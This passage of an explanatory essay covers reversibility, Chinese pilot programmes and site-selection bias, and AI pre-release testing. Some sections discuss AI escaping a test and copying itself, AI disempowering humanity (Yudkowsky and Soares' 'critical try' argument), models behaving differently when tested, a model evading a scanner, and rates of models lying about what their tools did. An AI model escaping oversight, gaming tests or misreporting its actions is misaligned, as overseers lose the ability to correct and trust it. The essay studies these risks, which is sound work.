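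This calculation assumes that the government always recognises a bad reform. If it does so only with probability q, and otherwise lets the bad reform run for both periods, the expected value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × [q(−10 − c) + (1 − q)(−20)], which simplifies to −4 + 0.6q(10 − c). Even if reversal causes no further loss (c = 0), the reform is worth trying only if q exceeds two thirds. If reversal causes a further loss of 2, q must exceed about 83%.

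An AI company that hosts its own models can restore last month's version quickly, so c is often small. A low q is more likely to be the problem, since evaluations can miss serious misbehaviour, as OpenAI's did with its long-running model. Anthropic's plan to audit models with many tests at once is largely an attempt to raise q.

Reversibility also has political value. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government choosing the speed and order of large reforms when both the overall result and the effect on any particular person are uncertain. They had Eastern Europe in mind. They show that a gradual package may be easier to start than a "big bang" that changes everything at once. One reason is that people who fear they will lose from the whole package may accept a first step if they can still turn back. Gradual reform may also attract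 more investment, because investors gain less by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland add that this investment can make the reform harder to reverse. A government that relies on being able to turn back should therefore expect turning back to become harder as the reform succeeds.

Even a good bet can be ruinous if people repeat it often enough. Suppose each trial in a long programme has a 2% chance of ending in unrecoverable failure. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 50 trials is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and it falls below one half at the 35th trial. A 90% chance of surviving all 50 would require cutting the risk to about 0.2% per trial. Learning can improve the odds considerably. If experience halved the risk after every ten trials, starting from 2%, the chance of surviving all 50 would be about 68%.

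### How China kept failures small

A government that can't reverse a reform can still limit the damage by trying it in a small area first. Suppose the government in the earlier example tries the reform in a tenth of the country, and a bad reform can't be reversed there. If the reform is good, the government extends it to everyone in the second period, for a total gain of 2 + 9 = 11. If it is bad, that tenth loses 2 and everyone else loses nothing. The expected value is 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which is higher than that of a nationwide trial with free reversal.

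| Where the government tries the reform first | Expected value if a bad reform is permanent | Expected value if reversal is free |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | −4 | 2 |
| Half the country | 0 | 3 |
| A tenth of the country | 3.2 | 3.8 |

These figures depend on the small trial correctly predicting how the reform would work elsewhere, which China's pilots often did not do, and on the damage staying where the trial takes place.

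Whether a country can run such trials depends partly on how it organises its government. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) compares two structures. In the M-form, or multi-divisional form, each unit handles all the tasks that have to fit together. China's regional governments worked this way, each running farming and a broad range of industries. In the U-form, or unitary form, each unit handles one kind of task for the whole organisation, as Soviet ministries did.

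The difference matters because a new policy never works exactly as planned, and someone has to adjust its parts so they fit together. A regional government can do this from direct knowledge. In the U-form, the centre has to do it using reports from specialised units, and a mistake in any report can spoil the result. A Soviet farm that wanted to switch from grain to vegetables had to deal with nine ministries. If each ministry's report were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all nine would be right only 63% of the time. A trial in one place would not spare the centre this work, and in the model a U-form organisation that experiments at all does best to experiment everywhere at once.

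An M-form organisation can choose the scale of its trials according to how likely a plan is to succeed. For example, an organisation might have two regions, spend one period's earnings to introduce a new plan in both, and value earnings one period later at 90% of earnings now. By the formulas of Qian and colleagues, trying the plan in one region is then better than doing nothing if its chance of success exceeds about 10%, while trying it in both at once is better than doing nothing only above about 18%. Above about 69%, trying it in both at once is also better than starting with one, because the expected loss from delaying the plan in the second region exceeds the expected saving from testing it in the first.

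These thresholds are low because, in the model, a success is permanent and the organisation can recover from a failure after one period. The model therefore explains why a country that can survive its failures might try many ideas that are unlikely to work, but it doesn't show that the country can survive those failures.

The historical evidence broadly fits the model. Soviet central planners were responsible for about 12 million planning indicators, while Chinese central planners never had more than 1,000, because China's regions did most of the coordination. In the late 1970s a couple of counties in Anhui and Sichuan, out of more than 2,000 in the country, began to replace collective farming with household farming. About 14% of rural households farmed this way in 1980, 45% in 1981 and 80% in 1982. The central government officially abandoned collective farming in 1984, when the share had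 passed 98%. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, launched its land-leasing reform nationwide in 1989.

But Qian and colleagues decide for themselves which reforms had a low chance of success, so their evidence is weaker than their mathematics. Their comparison also includes one industry, steel, in which the Soviet structure did better. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while China's rose from 13.3 million in 1969 to 61.6 million in 1989. They attribute the faster Soviet growth to specialisation, which is an advantage when people already know roughly what works.

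China sometimes contained failures by keeping the old system in place rather than by keeping trials local. In 1984 it introduced "dual-track" pricing in all provinces and sectors within a short time. The government kept the planned quantities and prices and let firms trade anything beyond those quantities at market prices. If the market had worked badly, the planned part of the economy would still have been there.

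#### The special economic zones

The special economic zones kept much bolder experiments within narrow limits. In the late 1970s many people were leaving Guangdong province for neighbouring Hong Kong, which was far richer. According to *The Laboratory of Capitalism* (2025), by ABRAZPE, a Brazilian association for export zones, the provincial leader Xi Zhongxun asked Beijing for permission to adopt "special policies and flexible measures". China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, agreed but said the central government had no money to offer. The zones could approve foreign investment up to a limit without asking Beijing and keep more of the foreign currency they earned. They could also try labour and land rules that would have been heretical elsewhere in China.

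Shenzhen, one of the first four zones, covered only 493 square kilometres until 2010 (*Shenzhen Special Economic Zone*, Kris Yotam's wiki), or about 0.005% of China's land. In *Reform and Opening To the Outside World Are A Great Experiment*, Deng (1985) said of Shenzhen that "if it fails, we can learn from the experience." But he called urban reform very risky because it changed the whole economic structure. The government had already issued 10 billion yuan more than it should have, and inflation was higher than expected. Deng thought these problems were manageable, but he said China's leaders had found the courage to begin urban reform only after rural reform had produced results.

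The Hinrich Foundation, which works on international trade, describes the zones as a controlled environment where officials could adjust reforms before spreading them. Shenzhen's output grew from 270 million yuan in 1980 to nearly 3.7 trillion yuan in 2024, according to Shenzhen Government Online. This growth is good evidence that the zone succeeded, but it doesn't show how well Beijing would have contained a failure.

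Beijing's control had limits. According to ChinaFile's *China Plays the Market*, Shenzhen officials announced without permission that they would turn the city's over-the-counter share market into an open stock exchange. Leaders in Beijing were furious and feared that other cities would follow. They moved quickly to regain control but avoided an open confrontation with Guangdong, by then one of the country's most powerful provinces. Even if a zone's borders may contain a bad land rule fairly well, officials elsewhere can still copy an idea from the zone.

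Keeping a trial small also does little good if the damage doesn't depend on its size. Bikini was remote, but fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test still reached people. One copy of a sufficiently capable AI system could do enormous harm if it escaped from a test and copied itself elsewhere, even if the test had given it to a hundred employees instead of a million customers.

### The argument that there will be only one try

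Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think advanced AI will create this problem in its most extreme form. They argue that developers will reach a critical try and will almost certainly fail it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers will eventually run AI that could kill or permanently overpower everyone if it tried.
2. If such a system does so, nobody will get a second attempt.
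3. Before then, developers can learn only from experiments that people survive, which means experiments on AI that is too weak to win.
4. That weaker AI will differ from the first dangerous AI in ways that matter, so methods that work on it may fail when developers most need them.
5. Developers understand AI too poorly to foresee those differences and allow for them.

The argument holds even if progress is gradual. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether AI will plateau on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Slow progress would give developers more time to study weak systems, but it would not remove the differences between those systems and the first dangerous one. The argument also doesn't depend on alignment having to be perfect. Yudkowsky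 and Soares accept that a careful designer could in principle leave some room for error, but deny that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today would produce a mostly good future.

Yudkowsky also argues that having many attempts at part of the problem doesn't refute the second premise. In 1940 French soldiers could fight German soldiers many times, and no single defeat had to be fatal. But France had only one chance to get its overall defence right. It had built the Maginot Line, a costly chain of forts, and had calculated that an attack through the forested Ardennes would be slow enough for its troops to respond. The Germans came through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. He makes the same point about plans to have several superintelligent systems keep one another in check, since people don't get to try another arrangement if the whole one fails.

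He supports the premise about weaker AI with an analogy to trust. You learn little about whether somebody would steal a billion dollars by lending them ten, even if their character stays the same, because they can see that stealing the billion would gain them much more. Similarly, an AI that can tell it would lose a fight with its developers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and the developers can't safely test what it would do if it could win.

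The Mars Observer probe shows how even careful engineers can fail when their tests don't reproduce the conditions of use. NASA launched the probe, which cost $813 million, in 1992 and lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of flight. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe, and he compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but didn't know why.

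In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that human scientists could solve all the difficulties he listed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### What the critics dispute

Most of his critics accept that there would be no second attempt after a catastrophe that kills everyone. They mainly dispute how much people can learn beforehand, and some also question whether there has to be a critical try.

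Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, which AI systems have when they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four forms. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to do so by coordinating. Many AIs might also disempower people without coordinating, either by all seeking power at around the same time or by doing so over a longer period. People have some influence over which of these situations they create, so Carlsmith treats the first premise as partly a matter of choice. He thinks people should try never to let any single AI be in a position to take over, but he expects the other forms to be harder to avoid while using superhuman AI throughout the economy.

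Carlsmith also points out that needing to succeed at the first attempt is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, generally by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to teach them what they need to know. AI developers might learn from ordinary research and from catching a system attempting to take over. But Carlsmith recognises that much of the worry about critical tries is that AI may not allow this kind of safe practice.

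Yudkowsky's examples show that a lack of second chances makes failure worse, but not that it makes failure likely. Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for six years before the fatal update, so its engineers got a great deal right without being able to visit the machine. A reader of *Irretrievability* observed that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky relies on his last two premises to argue that failure is likely.

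Another reader suggested thinking of all three disasters as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than its operators can correct it. Viking's engineers lost their means of correction, and Mars Observer's had no sensor to detect the build-up of vapour. The French misjudged the speed of both the attack and their own response. Thinking of the disasters this way helps to show that an AI trial would be more survivable with earlier detection, faster correction, and a means of correction that the AI can't disable. It doesn't show whether developers could achieve these things against an AI that is trying to evade them.

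Two researchers quoted in the same discussion are more hopeful about learning from earlier failures. Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get the critical try right, but he expects them to learn a lot about alignment from experiments before it. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study and correct the behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model is some evidence for this, since it evaded a scanner but wrote openly that it was doing so, though a more capable model might be harder to catch.

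Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn from weaker AI, only that they will learn enough. In the discussion, several readers agreed that this is the real disagreement, and one objected that the essay contains no argument that could establish how much learning carries over. That objection seems right, because historical analogies can show that lessons sometimes fail to carry over, but we can't infer from Mars Observer or the moon landing how often that will happen with AI.

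#### Could many small steps replace one leap?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the fourth premise by arguing that no single step has to involve a large gap. Suppose developers have an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. They ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, that successor builds another, and so on. No system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself, and the ability to check each new system would grow as the systems improved. The first AI would only need to be trustworthy enough to do research like that in its training, not to rule the world.

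Commenters objected that the plan assumes much of what it needs to prove. Developers would still have to align the first system, and they might not be able to tell whether its research was making successors safer or helping them escape oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly reply in their book that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the problem, and that developers couldn't trust one clever enough to solve it.

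The number of steps matters too. If each of 50 handovers had a 2% chance of failing in a way nobody could correct, the chance of getting through them all would again be only 36%. The plan works much better if each AI is more reliable than the one before, so that the risk falls with each handover. Its author hopes for this but says it is not obvious how hard it would be to arrange. The plan is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, which is how the essay uses it, but it does not make the critical try safe.

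Others think the last step could be fatal even if alignment is fairly easy. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which earlier steam machines had not needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. An inventor can add brakes after a crash, but a developer may not get to make an equally simple repair after a superintelligent AI escapes. A commenter replied that new problems can appear at any step without being likely at every step, and that developers will train many smaller versions before the dangerous one. This is a fair criticism of the essay's claim that people would "likely" die, although even a small chance of such a problem is serious when there is no second attempt.

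Uncertainty about how much carries over from survivable experiments is a reason to put off a critical try. If Christiano and Carlsmith are right that these experiments teach a lot, developers would gain a lot from running more of them first. If Yudkowsky is right, more experiments of the same kind will not be enough, and developers should wait until they understand AI much better. But waiting is valuable only if people use the time to learn, and competition can make it hard for any one company to wait. As the steam engine essay points out, a developer could know how to align a superintelligence and still skip the work because it feared that a rival would build one first.

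## Choosing pilot sites: what 633 Chinese experiments show

After deciding that a trial is worth running and that they could survive its failure, people have to choose where to run it, much as AI developers have to choose which inputs to test a model on. If the sites are unusual, the results can be badly misleading even when everyone reports honestly.

Suppose a policy raises annual growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and lowers it by 1 point in poor counties. A ministry runs a pilot in which 80% of the sites are rich, so the average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = +1.4 points. But only 30% of the country's counties are rich. After national roll-out, the average effect is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, so the policy slightly lowers average growth despite the gain in the pilot.

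Statisticians call this selection bias. Adding sites doesn't help if 80% of the new ones are rich too, since the ministry would get the same +1.4 and feel more confident about it. In this example, gains and losses balance when a third of the sites are rich, and any pilot with a larger share will look like a success. The ministry could correct the bias by measuring rich and poor counties separately and weighting the results by each group's national share. But it would need enough poor sites to measure the loss, and it would have to know that the policy's effect depends on wealth.

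### The record of 633 pilots

To find out how China chose its sites, the economists Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mention experimental points or zones. About 4,400 came from the central government and the rest from local governments. They grouped the documents by policy and identified 633 pilots started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The groups are broad, so trials of corn seed insurance, rice insurance and farmer training count as one pilot on agricultural technology and management. The average pilot lasted a little over two years and had 19 sites.

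Wang and Yang count a pilot as successful if the central government extended the policy to the whole country. They give a success rate of 53.9%, but 44.7% for all 633 pilots. The higher figure seems to leave out the hundred or so pilots that were still running. When a pilot failed, ministries usually stopped adding sites and seldom cancelled it.

The data include only pilots that the central government endorsed, not local trials that it ignored or never heard of. The 633 were therefore policies that ministries already considered promising, yet nearly half of those that finished didn't spread.

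These figures come from an October 2021 working paper. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in July 2025. In its abstract, Wang and Yang report the same three main findings: unrepresentative sites, extra effort during trials, and a central government that did not fully allow for either. They give no percentages there, and write "most experiments" where the earlier abstract had more than 80%.

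### Pilots went to richer places

China's official policy is to choose representative pilot sites. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, calls a balanced distribution the most important criterion, because pilots are supposed to produce knowledge for the whole country. Wang and Yang tested whether ministries achieved this by comparing average output per person in the chosen places with the average in places left out, in the year before each pilot began. They compared counties and cities only with others in the same province.

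They then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, to get a t-statistic. If the pilot counties were 3,000 yuan richer per person and the standard error was 1,500 yuan, the t-statistic would be 2. About a quarter of the pilots had only one site, which is too few to test, so they pooled each with four other single-site pilots picked at random.

The chosen sites were richer than other places in 80.7% of the pilots, and 50.5% of the pilots failed the test of representativeness at the 10% level. If ministries had chosen sites at random, about half the pilots would have had richer sites and about 10% would have failed the test. Wang and Yang found a similar bias when they compared total output, population or government revenue, and when they excluded Beijing, Shanghai and the other cities that the central government runs directly. The bias was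 strongest in finance, where the average t-statistic was 5.3, and weakest in transport, where it was 0.9.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a pilot's sites were representative. Pilots whose sites were whole provinces had fewer than five sites on average, so the test will often miss a real difference. That may partly explain why 72% of provincial pilots passed and only 29% of city pilots did.

For the carbon trading pilot of 2011, for example, the government chose Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei, which Wang and Yang describe as among the most developed places in the country. In an earlier draft, they wrote that these seven places together produced 25% of China's output. The government extended the policy to the whole country in 2021 without trying it anywhere else first.

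The bias toward rich sites was larger in pilots that began without a timetable for roll-out, with an average t-statistic of 2.95, against 2.12 for pilots with a timetable. A ministry that has already decided on roll-out may have an innocent reason to prefer rich sites, since it may only want to work out the procedures somewhere well run. That reason is less likely to explain the bias in pilots without a timetable, where the ministry presumably had more to learn.

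Pilots that involved several ministries were about as representative, on average, as those that involved one. The averages were 2.84 and 2.65, though Wang and Yang assign the higher figure to single-ministry pilots in their text and to multi-ministry pilots in their table. If the bias arose because richer governments are better at carrying out complicated policies, the multi-ministry pilots should have been much less representative.

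They also simulated a government that chose sites purely for the benefits it expected, with no concern for convincing sceptics. Fewer than 5% of the best designs had a t-statistic above 1, whereas the average for the real experiments was about 2.6. The simulation can't rule out every sensible motive, but it suggests that ministries were not designing careful experiments.

### How politics shaped the choice

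Wang and Yang estimate that political incentives account for nearly half of the bias towards rich places. Local officials who ran pilots that became national policy were 22.3% more likely to win promotion, while those whose pilots failed had no such advantage. The link between successful pilots and promotion is only a correlation, because able officials might run good pilots and win promotion for other reasons.

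Wang and Yang therefore followed the same cities over time. They predicted each leader's chance of promotion from age and rank, then checked whether a city joined more pilots when that chance was higher. Their estimate implies that a city joined about 0.14 more pilots a year when its leader's chance was 10 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.06. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Almost all of the effect came from ministries whose local offices answered to local governments. So the regional structure that made local trials easy for China to run also gave ambitious leaders more influence over them.

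Ministers also favoured provinces where they had worked. When a new minister had once worked full-time in a province, the number of pilots the ministry assigned there rose by 28.8%, while the number the province volunteered for hardly changed. Some ministers may have been returning favours, but others may have trusted former colleagues to run a pilot properly.

Beijing also avoided places with recent unrest, though a hundred more reported protests were associated with only roughly 0.2 to 0.4 fewer pilots the following year. A government that cares about stability has reason to start elsewhere, but it then learns less about how a policy works among discontented people.

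Choosing sites by lottery would remove much of this influence. Assigning sites rather than taking volunteers helps somewhat, since 61% of pilots with assigned sites passed the test, compared with 36% of those open to volunteers. But assignment lets ministers favour their old provinces. Forcing a place to take part could also produce a half-hearted trial, and Wang and Yang note that in practice both the centre and the local government had to agree. They also suggest that Beijing may motivate ambitious leaders partly by giving them a say in where pilots go.

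### The county fiscal reform

A reform of county budgets is the clearest example of what site selection can hide. In China, provinces supervise cities, and cities supervise counties. Critics argued that city control over money held rural counties back. From 2003, the central government let selected counties deal directly with the province, and by 2013 more than 1,100 counties had joined.

The first counties chosen were far richer than those left out, and the t-statistic for the difference reached 9.1 in the first two years. The government then chose poorer counties, which brought the t-statistic down to −6.2 by 2007. Towards the end, the selection was close to representative.

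Wang and Yang compared growth before and after each county joined, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Richer counties gained from the reform and poorer counties lost. An advantage from joining early, such as drawing business away from neighbours, is unlikely to explain why early counties did well, because the poor counties that joined in the early rounds lost about as much as those that joined later. When Wang and Yang projected the effects onto every county in China, the gains and losses cancelled out.

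A government that judged the reform after two years would have seen mostly counties that gained from it. China's government continued for more than ten waves, reached the counties that lost from it, and ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide. We don't know whether the poor results were the reason, but the government could not have seen them from the first waves alone.

The split between rich and poor may also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the reform helped growth, since their answers depended heavily on which years they studied. They may also have disagreed because the reform varied between counties. Wang and Yang mention that some counties gained control only over their budgets, while others took over all the powers of the city above them.

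### Extra effort during trials

Even a representative set of sites can mislead if officials work harder on a policy while Beijing is watching. To test for this, Wang and Yang used county spending in six broad fields, such as agriculture and infrastructure, from 1993 to 2006. They checked whether spending in a pilot's field rose when the pilot began, compared with other fields in the same county and with the same field in counties outside the pilot. This method, which economists call triple differences, accounts for counties that are getting richer overall and for fields where spending is growing everywhere.

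Each additional pilot in a field such as agriculture raised a county's spending in that field by about 5% while the pilot ran. The increase was larger where leaders had better prospects of promotion.

When a policy went national, Wang and Yang found no statistically clear increase in money for counties that had not been in the pilot. Their estimate for these counties is a third to a half of the estimate for pilot counties, so the roll-out may have brought some extra money, but less than the trials did. Ambition made no visible difference during the roll-out.

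Local leaders can put effort into a pilot in ways other than spending money. Wang and Yang compared the wording of the plans that local governments wrote for the same pilot, and found that leaders with better promotion prospects wrote plans that differed more from those of earlier participants. These leaders may have been looking for better solutions, or only trying to get Beijing's attention.

Extra effort also makes selection bias harder to correct. In the example of the rich and poor counties, suppose that extra money and attention add half a point to growth at every pilot site but end when the policy is rolled out.

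| | Average effect with normal effort | Average effect with extra effort during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sites, 80% of them rich | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Pilot results weighted to match the country | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| The whole country after roll-out | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Weighting the results gives the right answer when the sites make a normal effort, but if they make an extra effort, the ministry can correct perfectly for its choice of sites and still adopt a harmful policy. To prevent this, it would have to limit what the sites spend, or at least record the extra spending and adjust the results for it.

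### How Beijing read the results

If the central government knew that its pilots made policies look better than they were, it could discount the results. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for events that improved a site's results but were unrelated to the quality of the policy.

One such event was a land boom. County governments earn money when they convert farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on how flat the county is and partly on national interest rates, which affect demand for property. Counties can't control either, so Wang and Yang used the two together to isolate revenue gains due to luck. They estimate that if a pilot county's land revenue doubled this way, the policy being tested became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

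Beijing seems to have given the policy credit for the boom. The test assumes that land prices affected roll-out only by giving the county more money, and it fails if the boom also made the policy more useful. The effect is also surprisingly large for a change in one county, since the average pilot had 19 sites, so it may partly reflect booms that reached several sites at once.

The other event was a change of city leader after a pilot had begun. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the policy became 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before a pilot had no clear effect. Apart from the effect of incentives, policies were also more likely to go national when the leader changed during the pilot. This is harder to interpret, since longer pilots leave more time for a change and successful pilots may last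 longer.

Beijing may have judged the results in those cities correctly. If an ambitious new leader did make the policy work, Beijing's mistake was to expect the same results from leaders elsewhere who had less to gain.

Pilots with unrepresentative sites were also a little over 20 percentage points more likely to go national. This association was stronger among pilots that began without a timetable for roll-out, where ministries were presumably less committed. Beijing's failure to discount the results is therefore at least as good an explanation as the possibility that ministries chose rich sites because they already wanted the policy to succeed.

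Roll-out then favoured places that resembled the pilot sites. Wang and Yang measured how far each remaining county differed from the sites in output per person, government revenue and spending. Counties that were one standard deviation less similar grew 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more slowly each year after roll-out, compared with average growth of about 8%. Since most pilot sites were rich, a long run of such policies could widen the gap between regions. The effect was similar but much smaller for counties whose leaders had different career incentives from leaders at the pilot sites, and it disappeared when Wang and Yang controlled for differences between policies.

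### How much the effects shrank

Wang and Yang found that when policies went national, their average effect on growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than it had been at the pilot sites. A policy that seemed to add 1 percentage point to growth in the pilot would therefore add only about 0.26 points elsewhere. When they accounted for the choice of sites and the career incentives of local leaders, the estimated shrinkage rose to 85%. The 74% is easier to interpret, because accounting for these supposed causes of the gap might have been expected to reduce it.

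Some shrinkage would occur even in well-designed trials. Suppose ten policies would each add 1 point to growth, but luck raises the measured result by 1 point in five pilots and lowers it by 1 point in the other five. The ministry adopts the five policies that appear to add 2 points and drops the five that appear to add nothing. After roll-out, the adopted policies add 1 point, half of what the pilots showed, even though the sites were representative and nobody tried harder than usual. The figure of 74% therefore combines the effects of luck, site selection and extra effort. Wang and Yang argue that the last two are hard to separate, because richer places also tended to have more ambitious leaders.

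The 74% figure also covers only economic growth. A pilot on school meals or court procedure may achieve its purpose without speeding up local growth. It would be a mistake to discount every pilot's results by 74%, but a ministry that didn't discount them at all would usually have expected far too much.

### Site selection in American trials

Sites can also be unrepresentative even when officials aren't competing for promotion. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied Opower, a company that mailed American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Electric utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In each trial, only a randomly chosen group of households received reports, so the results for each site were much more reliable than those of a typical Chinese pilot.

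Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the energy savings at the next 101. Even after he adjusted for differences between the households, his predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The press at the time reported savings of around 2% of energy use, so the error was roughly a fifth to a third of the reported savings. In a national programme, an error of that size would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

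This happened without anyone exaggerating. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more eager to try the reports, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with households that used a lot of energy and could most easily cut back, and added others later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for evidence from elsewhere, and their customers then saved less. Allcott points out that these decisions were sensible. A utility with a limited budget should begin where it expects the largest savings, but others shouldn't treat its results as typical.

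Medicine has a similar problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but Allcott cites later research showing significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

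Opower's forecasts were wrong by much less than the 74% shrinkage in China, though the two figures measure different things. Random assignment within each site probably helped, and the households that received letters had no career incentive to save electricity. Allcott also found that trials at other sites predicted a programme's effect better than a non-random study at the site itself did. Biased sites are therefore a reason to choose sites better rather than give up on careful trials. However, Allcott thought that even 111 trials might not support an unbiased national forecast, because the sites differed in ways he couldn't observe.

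The choice of sites matters more for some policies than others, because an unusual site gives misleading results only if the policy works differently there. Allcott found that small-loan organisations that worked with researchers on trials differed from others on six of eight characteristics, such as size and cost per borrower. But Wang and Yang cite research that found little site selection bias in trials of small loans and cash payments to poor families, and other research that found little favourable selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies.

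### Did experimentation cause China's growth?

Wang and Yang state that they did not compare policy-making with and without pilots, so their findings don't show that China would have done better without them. A biased pilot can still be useful, especially when it fails. If a policy disappoints in rich counties with ambitious leaders and extra money, it will probably disappoint elsewhere too. Many of the 633 pilots may have spared the country a bad policy in this way.

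Economists have long disagreed about how much experimentation contributed to China's growth after 1978. One group, including Thomas Rawski and Barry Naughton, argues that gradual trial and error produced new institutions suited to Chinese conditions and avoided the disruption of sudden reform. Woo (1999), in *The Real Reasons for China's Growth*, calls this the experimentalist school and argues against it. He supports what he calls the convergence school, which holds that China grew because it moved towards an ordinary market economy, as its East Asian neighbours had done earlier.

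Woo puts great weight on where people worked when the reforms began. In 1978, 72% of Chinese workers were in collective farming and less than 19% in state enterprises. Many farm workers could leave without much loss of output, so new firms could hire them while the state sector carried on as before. In Russia, the state employed about 99% of workers in 1985, counting collective farms as state enterprises. New firms there could grow only if state firms shrank, but subsidies kept state firms going. Gradual reform under communist governments also failed in Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union each time it was tried.

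Vietnam is his best evidence, because it had an economy like China's but reformed differently. It tried gradual reform from 1985 to 1988, and inflation rose while growth stayed the same. In 1989, it freed prices, devalued its currency sharply, tightened credit and returned collective farms to families at about the same time. Growth accelerated and inflation ended. About 77% of Vietnam's workers were in agriculture, so, like China, it could move people from farms into new businesses. This is good evidence that a mainly agricultural country could reform quickly and prosper. But Vietnam's reformers could learn from a decade of Chinese experience, and one country's results can't show how a sudden national reform would have gone in China in 1978.

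Woo also denies that China's leaders chose gradual reform as a method of learning. He describes it as a compromise between conservatives who wanted to keep central planning and liberals who wanted markets, and he says the party kept revising its stated goal as the balance between them changed. Sachs and Woo (1997), in *Understanding China's Economic Performance*, add that China's recent policies were bringing its institutions closer to those of other market economies, which suggests that its leaders already knew what such an economy needed.

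This is a strong objection to the idea that China discovered a new economic system by experiment, but a weaker one to pilots. People can agree on a goal and still not know how to reach it, and if leaders were deadlocked, a local trial may have been the only reform that both sides would accept. The two accounts are hard to separate in the case of household farming. Woo counts the freeing of agriculture as a rapid and comprehensive reform, which it was by the early 1980s, but it had begun in a few counties before it spread to almost every rural household.

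More recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on who starts the experiment. Using county histories from 1976 to 2005, *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* finds that reforms that began locally raised growth mainly by making the economy more productive, while centrally sponsored reforms did so mainly by increasing investment. That would fit the extra spending in the official pilots, although neither study tests the connection. The county study also finds that suiting a place's conditions mattered more for the spread of local reforms than for the spread of centrally sponsored ones. Wang and Yang's data leave out local experiments that never won central backing, so the 633 official pilots may understate how much China gained from trial and error as a whole.

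## Testing AI models under conditions that match real use

Testing an AI model before release is useful only if the model behaves during the test as it will afterwards. A test can mislead developers in three main ways. The inputs may be unlike those that users will send, as China's mostly rich pilot sites were unlike the rest of the country. The model may recognise the test and change its behaviour, as county leaders tried harder while Beijing was watching. Or developers may have trained the model on cases so similar to the test that its score improves but little else does, much as policies worked less well in counties that didn't resemble the pilot sites.

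### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually test models on prompts they expect to provoke failures. The results show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. A model that fails on 5% of these prompts might misbehave once in a thousand ordinary conversations or once in a million.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating the ordinary rate, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a summary for general readers, while Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the experiments in full. The method has five steps:

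1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another AI model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the team freezes the resulting rates as its forecasts. If the grader flags 50 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
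5. After release, the team grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they worked out in retrospect what the method would have forecast. For GPT-5.4 they froze the forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in use. These are some of the best and worst results, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

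| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
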